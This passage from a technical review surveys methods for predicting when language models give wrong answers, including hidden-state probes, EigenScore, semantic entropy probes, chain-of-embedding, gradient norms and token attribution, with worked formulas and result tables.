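A refinement called relative distance takes the token's distance to a second mean, computed on background text, and subtracts it from the original distance. The table gives prediction rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. The first three datasets are summarisation tasks, and the rest test question answering. Accuracy measures quality for GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), and AlignScore measures it for the others.

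| Dataset | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Azaria and Mitchell's network | Relative distance plus probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | −0.13 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| SamSum | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| PubMedQA | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| MedQUAD | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| CoQA | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
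| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GSM8K | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.82 |

The distance method did best on eight of the eleven datasets in this comparison and had the best average rank of all 14 methods tested, but on CNN/DailyMail it was barely better than random. The distances also helped more on some datasets than on others. On GSM8K, they scored 0.61 without the answer's probability, which scored 0.38 alone. On TriviaQA, they scored only 0.39 by themselves, and adding them to the probability raised its score by only about 0.01.

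Vazhentsev and colleagues also adapted the method to score individual claims by Mistral 7B. The distances had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.72 for claim-conditioned probability. Combining the two gave 0.75.

### Reading the tokens in order

Averaging over a whole sentence can hide a sign of error at a single token. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, give the example "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", where one of their measures jumped at "Portugal" (Praia is the capital of Cape Verde). They therefore trained a small transformer to read the measurements for every token in order.

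The method assumes that uncertainty affects how widely a token's hidden states are dispersed across the layers. It uses three numbers per token:

- **Generalised variance** is the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix of the token's hidden states across layers. It rises as the hidden states spread through a larger volume.
- **Circular variance** measures how much their directions differ.
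- **Token entropy** is the only one of the three that comes from the output probabilities.

To compute circular variance, scale the hidden state from each layer to length 1, average the results and subtract the length of the average from 1:

c = 1 − ‖average of h(ℓ) / ‖h(ℓ)‖ over all layers‖

If all the hidden states point the same way, c is 0. If there are two layers and their hidden states are at right angles, the average has length 0.71 and c is 0.29. The full method also gives the transformer a compressed version of the hidden states.

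The full method had an average AUROC of 0.795 across the datasets and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The strongest competitor, which used attention weights and token probabilities, averaged 0.764. On some tasks, no method worked well. For example, none exceeded 0.53 on MMLU with Llama 3.2 3B.

Srey and colleagues then tested parts of the method separately on Ministral 8B:

| Input or design | Average AUROC |
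|---|---|
| Generalised and circular variance | 0.713 |
| The two variances plus token entropy | 0.763 |
| Hidden states | 0.755 |
| Full method | 0.781 |
| Full method with a recurrent network instead of a transformer | 0.738 |

Three measures per token did about as well as the full hidden states. In *From Signals to Transfer*, the same measures did clearly worse than hidden states with a linear classifier. The new result suggests that reading them in sequence recovers some useful information, although it comes from only one model.

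Capital One, an American bank, already uses another sequence classifier, which Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) built and describe in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*. It is part of a system that retrieves documents for customer support agents and uses Llama 3.1 8B to write answers from them. The classifier is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a running summary. Its output determines whether the agent sees the answer. The paper describes the classifier's inputs as feed-forward activations, but the formulas define them as the answer tokens' hidden states at layer 16 or 32.

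Experts produced the training labels by reviewing answers that agents had rated. Training adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss for the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each batch. The penalty raised the AUROC from 0.741 to 0.772, compared with 0.663 for a method based on logits and 0.634 for a fine-tuned commercial detector that reads only text.

Without any filtering, 90% of the answers were correct. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the system withheld 30% of its answers, and 95% of the rest were correct. This halved the error rate among displayed answers, but the system also withheld 27% of the correct answers. By these figures, roughly four in five withheld answers were correct. Using layer 16 instead of the final layer gave similar results, with 97% of displayed answers correct and 31% withheld. Because the documents are confidential, outside researchers can't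 repeat the test on the same data.

A probe can also use the hidden states of just a few tokens. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) select the tokens whose logits indicate the most uncertainty and combine their hidden states for a probe. This avoids having to find the exact answer tokens, as Orgad and colleagues did. Zhou and colleagues report that the probe outperforms the uncertainty scores themselves. But they also found that misleading text in the prompt often made models give wrong answers with low uncertainty. In those cases, the most uncertain tokens may not contain the error.

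### Probing intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, recheck it and try another approach before they finish. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states predict if each intermediate answer is correct. They split reasoning traces at paragraphs containing a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the intermediate answer from each part and compared it with the correct answer. The researchers merged parts without an answer into the nearest part that had one.

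The probe used the final layer's hidden state at the last token of each part. It could be a small neural network, but a linear probe often did best in the researchers' search over settings. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 on three maths datasets and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across six models and four datasets, so the scores were usually close to real probabilities.

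Some of the signal appeared before the model had stated the intermediate answer. On MATH, a probe for the same Llama-based model was 79% accurate at its best. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower a tenth of the way through a part and 10 points lower halfway through. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of the model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so always guessing "correct" would be about 77% accurate. The AUROC of 0.84 at the end of each part is better evidence that the probe can separate right answers from wrong ones.

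Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model once its confidence in an intermediate answer passed a threshold. The results on MATH were:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model finish | 88.6% | none |
| Stop at confidence 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at confidence 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

At a similar length, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for stopping at a probe threshold of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has information about correctness that it doesn't use efficiently. Part of that information may just be that the model has already reached the same answer several times.

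*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) treats entropy and two other uncertainty measures as time series over the whole reasoning trace. On maths and logic tasks, these series strongly predicted whether the final answer was correct.

### Checking a step through its attribution graph

A model can reach a correct answer despite a faulty step, or make only one mistake on the way to a wrong answer. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to detect individual faulty steps from how Llama 3.1 8B computed them. They studied an ordinary instruction-tuned model because reasoning models backtrack, which makes single steps harder to isolate.

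The method first replaces the feed-forward part of each layer with a transcoder, a network trained to give nearly the same output using only a few active features. These features are easier for people to interpret than the original activations. For each reasoning step, the researchers then trace influence backwards from the output logits through the features to the input tokens. This produces an attribution graph. Its nodes are tokens, features and logits, and its connections show how strongly one node influenced another.

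After keeping the most influential parts of the graph, the researchers summarise it with statistics such as the number of active features, their average strength and how densely they connect. A classifier built from many small decision trees uses these statistics to predict whether the step is correct. Its AUROC was higher than that of every other method they tested:

| Method | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | School maths problems |
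|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-graph classifier | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Best method using outputs | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe on the step's average hidden state | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The linear probe did far worse here than the probes on intermediate answers. The studies used different models and tokens, and a faulty step may be harder to detect than a wrong answer. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, and catching 95% of the errors would mean also flagging 79% of the correct steps. For arithmetic, catching the same share of errors would mean flagging 37% of the correct steps.

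The graph's overall shape mattered less than its individual features. Removing the statistics about connections lowered the arithmetic AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those about the strength and influence of individual features lowered it to 0.883. The classifier transferred poorly between tasks.

Unlike a probe score, the graph can point to a possible cause of an error. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After finding that 5 + 9 = 14, it multiplied 7 by 14 too early. Zhao and colleagues traced this to a strongly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 14 and 7 and went on to the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two cases are evidence that the features helped cause the errors. Zhao and colleagues think the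 method requires too much computation for routine checking.

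## Can hidden states reveal uncertainty without correctness labels?

Most of the detectors discussed so far learn from correctness labels, which cost money and may not exist for the questions a developer cares about. Some methods instead rely on an assumption about how a model behaves when it is likely to be wrong. EigenScore measures how far apart the hidden states of sampled answers lie, on the assumption that they spread out when the model is likely to be wrong. Semantic entropy probes estimate from a single hidden state how much the sampled answers would disagree. Chain-of-embedding and a related method use changes from layer to layer as signs of error, and gradient norms measure how sensitive an answer's probability is to small changes in the model's weights. Researchers still use correctness labels, but only to test these scores.

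### Spread across sampled answers

Semantic entropy needs a second model to decide which sampled answers mean the same thing. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, avoid this by comparing the answers' hidden states directly. Their EigenScore uses ten sampled answers to a question and takes the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer:

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI)

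K is the number of answers, and Σ is a K × K matrix that records how similar each pair of answers is. Each entry is the dot product of two answers' hidden states, after subtracting from each hidden state the mean of its own numbers. The term αI adds 0.001 to each diagonal entry, which keeps the determinant above zero when answers are identical.

The determinant grows with the volume that the answer vectors span. Suppose there are only two answers, each hidden state has four numbers, and the first answer's is (1, −1, 0, 0). The determinant is then the product of the two diagonal entries minus the square of the entry for the pair. With base-10 logarithms, which match the scores in Chen and colleagues' examples, the results are:

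| Second answer's hidden state | Diagonal entries | Entry for the pair | Determinant | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical: (1, −1, 0, 0) | 2.001 and 2.001 | 2 | 0.004 | −1.20 |
| Similar: (0.9, −0.9, 0.1, −0.1) | 2.001 and 1.641 | 1.8 | 0.044 | −0.68 |
| Unrelated: (0, 0, 1, −1) | 2.001 and 2.001 | 0 | 4.004 | 0.30 |

A higher EigenScore means more uncertainty. On LLaMA 7B, a Meta model from 2023, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.80 on CoQA and 0.82 on SQuAD, two sets of questions about a supplied passage. Word overlap between the samples had an AUROC of 0.75 on both. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, EigenScore did slightly worse than the length-normalised probability of a single answer.

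Later tests of EigenScore were less favourable. Chen and colleagues had judged whether answers were correct partly by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that EigenScore's measured performance fell by up to 30.4% when a language model judged correctness instead. It also found that simple rules based on answer length often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors.

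EigenScore also can't distinguish a repeated right answer from a repeated wrong one. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA 7B which team had won the most Stanley Cups, all ten samples were "the detroit red wings", but the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. The score was −2.63, the same as for a question the model had answered correctly ten times.

Their partial remedy is feature clipping. They observed that repeated wrong answers tended to occur when the second-to-last layer's hidden states contained many extreme values. Clipping replaces any value in the top or bottom 0.2% of recently recorded values with the cut-off value, which should make the model less likely to repeat itself. This improved all three sampling-based methods they tried, by at most 0.018 in AUROC.

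### Imitating a costlier score

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) trains a standard linear probe on a single hidden state, using semantic entropy instead of correctness labels. For each training question, the researchers sample ten answers in addition to the greedy one and compute their semantic entropy. They label each question as high or low entropy, using the cut-off that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. For entropies of 0, 0.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the cut-off would fall between 0.2 and 1.6.

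Training the probe requires sampling because the target for each question is its semantic entropy, which is computed from several of the model's answers. The questions don't need to come with correct answers, so any suitable set will do. Once trained, the probe needs only one hidden state, which can even come from the end of the question, before the model has answered.

The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Some of this performance may come from recognising the type of question. BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, has many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because their answers can have few different meanings. Kossen and colleagues think this explains why even probes on early layers of Llama 2 7B did very well on BioASQ.

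A better test paired each trivia question with a passage containing its answer. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted chance of high entropy also dropped, although its training data included no such passages.

The semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness labels when the test questions resembled the training data, with average AUROC differences ranging from 0.020 lower to 0.028 higher. On new tasks, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, but still lower than that of semantic entropy computed from ten samples. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to predict from hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends partly on facts outside it. A probe trained on correctness might also learn which topics the model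 tends to get right in one dataset, which would be little help in another.

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) groups sampled answers by meaning and turns the groups into a multiple-choice question, with "None of the above" as an extra option. The probability the model gives an option is its confidence in that answer. With eight extra samples, this score had an AUROC of 0.940 for Qwen2.5 32B on TriviaQA. Listing every sample as a separate option lowered the AUROC to 0.874, because equivalent options then split the probability.

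Cao and colleagues then trained a probe to predict this confidence from a hidden state. On data like its training data, it did about as well as a probe trained on correctness labels. On other data, it did substantially better than both that probe and a semantic entropy probe. However, the comparison probably puts the semantic entropy probe at a disadvantage, because it uses the Brier score and that probe predicts the probability of high entropy, not of a wrong answer.

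*FLUE*, by Gao, Gong and colleagues, imitates the samples themselves. It takes several upper layers with similar hidden states and mixes those states using random weights. Each mixture serves as a sample, so the model has to run only once. The mixing needs no labels, but a learned model then combines the scores for individual tokens into a score for the answer. Averaged over eight models, FLUE did better than semantic entropy on three of five datasets, but on Llama 3.1 8B it did worse on all five.

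### Change from layer to layer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, use only one answer. They average the hidden states of its tokens at each layer, which gives a path from the starting vectors to the last layer. For each step along the path they measure the distance moved, M, and the angle between the old and new vectors, A. Their simpler score, CoE-R, is

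CoE-R = average over steps of (M / M₀ − A / A₀)

where M₀ and A₀ are the distance and angle between the two ends of the path. Suppose a model has two layers and hidden states of two numbers, and the path runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If it passes through (0.5, 0.5), it is a straight line and scores 0. If it passes through (2, 2), the angles are the same but each step is about three times as long, and the score is 1.08.

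A high score is supposed to indicate a correct answer, so a short, direct path with large changes of direction should indicate an error. Wang and colleagues arrived at this idea by analogy with people, who often make mistakes when they answer quickly and intuitively. The analogy is loose, but the pattern appeared in Qwen2 7B's answers on four kinds of task.

A second version, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow of length M pointing at angle A, averages the arrows and takes the length of the result. This limits the effect of a single unusual step. The table gives average AUROC over seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters:

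| Task | CoE-R | CoE-C | Token entropy | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Reasoning | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Both versions beat the other methods on average, but their scores outside mathematics are modest. Wang and colleagues also compared the two versions with a detector trained on correctness labels from TruthfulQA, using Llama 3 8B. On TruthfulQA, the trained detector scored 0.83 and CoE-C scored 0.75. On two maths datasets, the trained detector was slightly worse than chance, while CoE-C scored 0.71 and 0.75.

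CoE-R failed seriously in one case that the averages don't show. On maths answers from Qwen1.5 7B, its AUROC was 0.38, so it tended to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. The distances alone scored 0.75, so the angles must have tended to rank wrong answers above right ones for this model. CoE-C scored 0.77 on the same answers.

*Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, which follows each token separately. At every layer ℓ, it computes s(ℓ), the cosine similarity between the token's hidden state and its final hidden state. This is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the paper's examples, when the model was uncertain, the similarity fluctuated for longer in the early layers and then rose more slowly.

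The method finds the layer τ where the similarity curve bends most sharply, ignoring the first few layers, and then computes two scores:

stability = 1 − variance of s(ℓ) from layer 1 to layer τ

convergence = average increase in s(ℓ) per layer from τ to the last layer L

Higher values of both scores are supposed to mean more confidence. The method averages the two scores for each token, then sums these averages, weighted by the attention each token receives from the last token. The weights come from the attention head that spreads its attention most evenly on data from the target task.

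The increases in similarity used in the convergence score add up to the total rise from layer τ to the final layer, where similarity is always 1, so the score equals (1 − s(τ)) / (L − τ). In a 32-layer model with its bend at layer 20, a token with a similarity of 0.4 at layer 20 scores 0.05, while a token that has already reached 0.9 scores only 0.008. The lower score for the token that settled earlier seems to conflict with the idea that early settling is a sign of confidence.

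Averaging the two scores reportedly gave an AUROC of 0.84 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy. But either score alone was often close to chance. On CoQA with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, stability scored 0.51 and convergence 0.47, while their average scored 0.77. Two weak scores can complement each other, but a gain this large from simple averaging needs independent replication.

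Chain-of-embedding treats a long detour in the hidden states as a sign of a correct answer, while Bu and colleagues treat early fluctuation as a sign of error. These claims may be compatible, because a hidden state can move a long way by growing longer without changing direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, and both methods treat instability in direction as a sign of error. Some later work uses correctness labels again. Liang and colleagues describe GHOST, a 2026 method that records similar distances and directions between adjacent layers and learns from the labels how to interpret them.

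### Sensitivity to the weights

A model's hidden states depend on its weights, and many slightly different sets of weights could fit the same training data. If those sets would assign very different probabilities to the same answer, the model probably hasn't learned enough to determine the answer. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that more training data wouldn't remove, for example because a question has several valid answers.

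Measuring epistemic uncertainty directly would require many versions of the model. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, estimate it from one version using two approximations. The first treats the answer's probability p as a straight-line function of the weights near their trained values θ*:

p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + g · (θ − θ*)

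The gradient g lists how quickly p changes with each weight. Under this approximation, the variance of p is gᵀCg, where C is the covariance matrix of the plausible weights. For a model with billions of weights, C is far too large to compute.

The second approximation assumes that every weight is equally uncertain and that errors in different weights are unrelated. C then becomes a constant times the identity matrix, and the variance is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, ‖g‖². With two weights and a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), the score would be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. If the training data had fixed the second weight exactly, the true value would be only 0.09.

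Grünefeld and colleagues argue that this crude assumption is safer than estimating C from the wrong data, since developers rarely release their training data. They tested this on DistilBERT, a small language model they trained to classify newsgroup posts. Using the assumption, they ranked posts by uncertainty much as they did using the full training data, with a rank correlation of 0.979. When they estimated C from posts in a single group of topics instead, the correlation was 0.920 to 0.962.

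For an answer of several tokens, the method uses the gradient of their average probability. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty as p(1 − p), averaged over the tokens. These are average AUROC values for four language models:

| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Output variance, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |
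| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The combined score was the best method on TruthfulQA, but asking the model was clearly better on TriviaQA. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that gradients help when a question sets a popular misconception against the truth, but help little when it tests recall of a fact. However, the combined score performs about equally well on both datasets, and the ranking changes mainly because asking the model works much less well on TruthfulQA. Most of the combined score's performance comes from the output probabilities. Adding the gradient norm raised AUROC by 0.03 on TruthfulQA, and its effect on TriviaQA was not statistically significant.

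The second approximation drops a constant that is different for every model, so scores from two models aren't comparable. When the researchers trained a classifier on the scores of three models and tested it on the fourth, it did no better than chance. In some cases the relationship between gradient norm and correctness reversed.

### Before a label-free score can be used

A developer who wants to withhold doubtful answers still needs a threshold, and choosing one usually takes labelled answers. For example, Chen and colleagues chose an EigenScore threshold of −1.74 for their LLaMA 7B examples because it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

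Labels are also the only reliable way to find out whether a score has reversed, as CoE-R did on Qwen1.5 7B. Without them, a developer could unknowingly withhold the better answers and show the worse ones. Some methods also need unlabelled data from the target task, such as the questions that Bu and colleagues use to choose an attention head. *STEP* (2026) notes more generally that unsupervised methods can still require fitting to the target data and can generalise poorly to inputs with a different structure.

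Errors that the model repeats are a deeper problem, because no threshold can fix them. The weakness that Tan and colleagues found in semantic entropy appears across four models and two datasets, where the method's AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Repeated errors have close to the lowest possible entropy, so correct answers can't score much lower. EigenScore also measures disagreement between sampled answers, and semantic entropy probes learn to predict it, so both should have the same weakness.

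Chain-of-embedding, hidden-state dynamics and gradient norms don't depend on disagreement between samples, so they could in principle detect errors that a model repeats across samples. CoE-C's score of 0.75 on TruthfulQA is encouraging because the benchmark tests common misconceptions, which a model is likely to repeat. Tan and colleagues did not test these methods, but they tested three other label-free methods on repeated errors. A probe trained on labels from a different dataset beat all three in seven of eight comparisons.

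## How can attributions over the question's tokens predict a wrong answer?

A hidden state combines information from the whole question, so a probe can flag an answer as likely wrong without showing which words led to it. Token attribution scores each token in the question by how much it contributed to a chosen output, such as the probability of "Canberra" after "What is the capital of Australia?". If a model uses the question differently when it is about to be wrong, these scores could help predict the error.

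### Ways to divide the credit

Attribution methods can disagree even about a very simple model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁x₂. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, but setting either input to 0 makes the output 0.

Token removal deletes or masks one token at a time and measures how far the output falls. In the example, setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each input gets an attribution of 1. The two attributions sum to 2, which is more than the output of 1.

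Gradient times input avoids running the model again for every token. It multiplies each input by the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that input. Both slopes are 1 in the example, so both inputs again get 1. In a language model, each token's input is its starting vector, so the method multiplies every number in the vector by its slope and adds up the products. Its weakness is that a slope describes only the effect of tiny changes. If the model is nearly certain of "Canberra", slightly altering "Australia" may barely affect the probability, even though removing the word would change it much more.

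Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline input x′, often all zeros, to the real input x:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and software approximates the integral with a few dozen points. With a baseline of (0, 0), both slopes in the example rise steadily from 0 to 1, so each input gets 0.5. The attributions always add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline output, but they depend on the baseline. Starting from (1, 0) gives the first input 0 and the second input 1, because only the second changes along the way.

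Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. The method adds the tokens one at a time and records how much each one raises the output, then averages over all possible orders:

attribution of token i = average over orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is the set of tokens that came before i, and v is the output when only the listed tokens are present. In the example, whichever input comes first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each averages 0.5. An exact calculation for 20 tokens requires the output for over a million subsets, so SHAP, a popular method, estimates the values from a sample of subsets. LIME, a related method, also runs the model on many randomly masked versions of the input, then fits a linear formula to the outputs and uses the weight on each token as that token's attribution.

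Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it backwards through the network as relevance. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. If a unit with relevance 0.6 received 2 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs would get 0.4 and 0.2.

Attention weights are easier to obtain than any of these, but *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they don't directly measure how much a token influences the output. A head may give a token a lot of weight and copy information from it that later layers ignore.

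### Few words or many

Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, proposed that a model relies on a few key words when it knows the answer and spreads its reliance over many words when it doesn't. Their example uses Falcon 40B, an open model from 2023. When the model correctly named Malta as the island where the resort town of Sliema lies, the attributions were concentrated on "town" and "island". When it wrongly named Robert the Bruce, instead of William Wallace, as the Scottish hero made guardian of Scotland in 1297, the attributions were spread over the whole question.

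Attribution entropy puts a number on this spread. First, divide the size of each token's attribution by the total to get its share s. Then compute

attribution entropy = −Σ s ln s

Suppose a question has six tokens with attribution shares of 0.70, 0.20, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Their entropy terms, −p ln p, are 0.250, 0.322, 0.129, 0.105, 0.078 and 0.046, which sum to 0.93 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) An even spread over the six tokens would give the maximum, ln 6, or 1.79 nats. The maximum rises with the number of tokens, reaching 3.00 nats for 20, so a fair comparison between questions should divide each entropy by its maximum. The two six-token examples would then score 0.52 and 1.

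There are two reasons to doubt the hypothesis before testing it. Some questions require the model to combine several clues, so a right answer may have high attribution entropy. A model may also give a wrong answer with low attribution entropy because it relied too heavily on one misleading word.

Snyder and colleagues tested six models from the OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon families, with 6.7 to 40 billion parameters. One dataset contained 10,000 trivia questions, and three others covered only capitals, company founders or people's birthplaces. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, a rule that agreed with human judgement in 98 of 100 cases.

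They trained separate classifiers on four kinds of input, all taken at the first token the model generated. The attribution classifier was a recurrent network, because questions vary in length, and it used integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. The others were small networks that used the output probabilities or the last layer's attention scores or feed-forward activations. These are the AUROC values over the 24 combinations of model and dataset:

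| Input | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Output probabilities | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Attention scores | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Feed-forward activations | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

For Falcon 40B on birthplaces, the classifier scored 0.81 using attention scores and 0.76 using activations. Activations gave their best result, 0.82 with the same model, when the classifier was trained on all four datasets together. Integrated gradients scored between 0.40 and 0.60 in 20 of the 24 cases. A classifier that used all four inputs did no better than the best single input.

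Contrary to the hypothesis, attribution entropy was lower on average for wrong answers on the three single-topic datasets. It was slightly higher for wrong answers on the trivia questions, but all the differences were small.

The experiment was a weak test of the hypothesis, though. The first generated token was almost always a line break, so the attributions showed which words led the model to start a new line rather than to answer "Malta". Hidden states don't have this problem, because at that point they can already contain information about the coming answer. Snyder and colleagues also tried the last token and combinations of all the generated tokens, but found no meaningful improvement in preliminary results.

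The attribution classifier may also have trained badly. On capitals, it scored only 0.34 to 0.40 for the three smaller models. With about 2,000 test questions, those scores are too far below 0.5 to be chance, and a classifier that had learned a real pattern shouldn't rank similar questions backwards.

### Which words the model relied on

Attribution entropy ignores which words receive the attribution. It would be the same if "What" and "Australia" swapped their shares of the attribution, although a model that relied mainly on "What" would be much less likely to name the right capital. An earlier method grouped the attributions by type of word, which kept this information.

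In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) tried to predict a question-answering model's errors in a new domain without access to its internal values. The model was RoBERTa, a small language model trained to select the answer from a passage. They computed attributions with LIME or SHAP, then added them up by part of speech and by whether the word was in the question or the passage. For example, one total covered all the proper nouns in the question. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 500 labelled examples from the new domain to predict from these totals whether the answer was correct.

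To isolate the benefit of attributions, they trained another random forest on the same kinds of features without them, such as word types, passage length and the model's probabilities. The table gives the accuracy of each at predicting whether an answer was correct:

| New domain | Without attributions | With LIME attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with a misleading sentence added | 63.6% | 70.3% |
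| TriviaQA | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions that often need several facts) | 64.7% | 65.7% |

The gain was large only on the passages with an added sentence. That sentence shares many words with the question but contains a wrong answer, for example by describing a similar event involving a different person. A model that selects the wrong answer has probably given too little weight to the name in the question, and the total attribution for proper nouns can reveal this. When this random forest selected which quarter of the questions to answer, the average word overlap with the reference answers was 92.3 out of 100, compared with 82.9 without attributions. Ordinary errors seem much harder to detect from these totals.

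Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to ChatGPT's answers in *Usable XAI*. They suspected that models hallucinate when a command such as "tell me a story" outweighs the subject of the request, for example a king who never existed. Because ChatGPT's gradients aren't available, they computed attributions with Vicuna 7B, a small open model, using a version of gradient times input. They averaged the attributions for each part of speech and trained a support vector machine (a standard classifier) on the resulting 82 numbers per answer to detect hallucinations.

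By the published figures, the detector could barely tell hallucinated answers from sound ones. It flagged 74% of the hallucinated answers and about 60% of the sound ones. Its accuracy was 70.2%, close to the 73.0% of a fact-checking system that used GPT-4. Random guessing had a precision of 88%, so about 88% of the test answers contained hallucinations, and labelling every answer a hallucination would have been about 88% accurate.

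### Removing the misleading word

The most developed version of this approach looks for a word that pulls the model towards a wrong answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) gives the example of a model asked which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. Both men fit the first clue, and the second rules out Clapton, yet the model chooses him. This may be because the training data links "Warner Bros. Records" more strongly to Clapton than to Stewart.

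They describe this as a competition between "keys", which are learned associations that lead to particular answers:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(key | question) × P(answer | question, key)

The sum is over all the keys. If the model knows the relevant facts, the right key almost certainly leads to the right answer and the wrong key to the wrong one. The odds of one answer over the other then depend on how common each key was in training and how strongly the question's wording is associated with it. Other things being equal, if the wrong key was twice as common and the wording was three times as typical of it, the model would favour the wrong answer by six to one.

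To test part of this account, Tong and colleagues continued training three small models on sentences about fictional people. The more often a person appeared with an institution, the more the institution's name later shifted the models towards that person, even when the institution fitted both candidates. The size of the effect varied about tenfold between models.

They also studied Llama 3.1 8B on ScientistQA, whose questions ask for one of two scientists. For questions where the model knew the relevant facts, they neutralised one key phrase at a time by replacing its starting vectors with the average vector of the model's vocabulary. This changed the difference between the two candidates' log-probabilities by 0.45 on average when the model was wrong and 0.50 when it was right. Neutralising other phrases of the same length had almost no effect. The model therefore relied strongly on a few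 words whether its answer was right or wrong, which may be why attribution entropy works so poorly.

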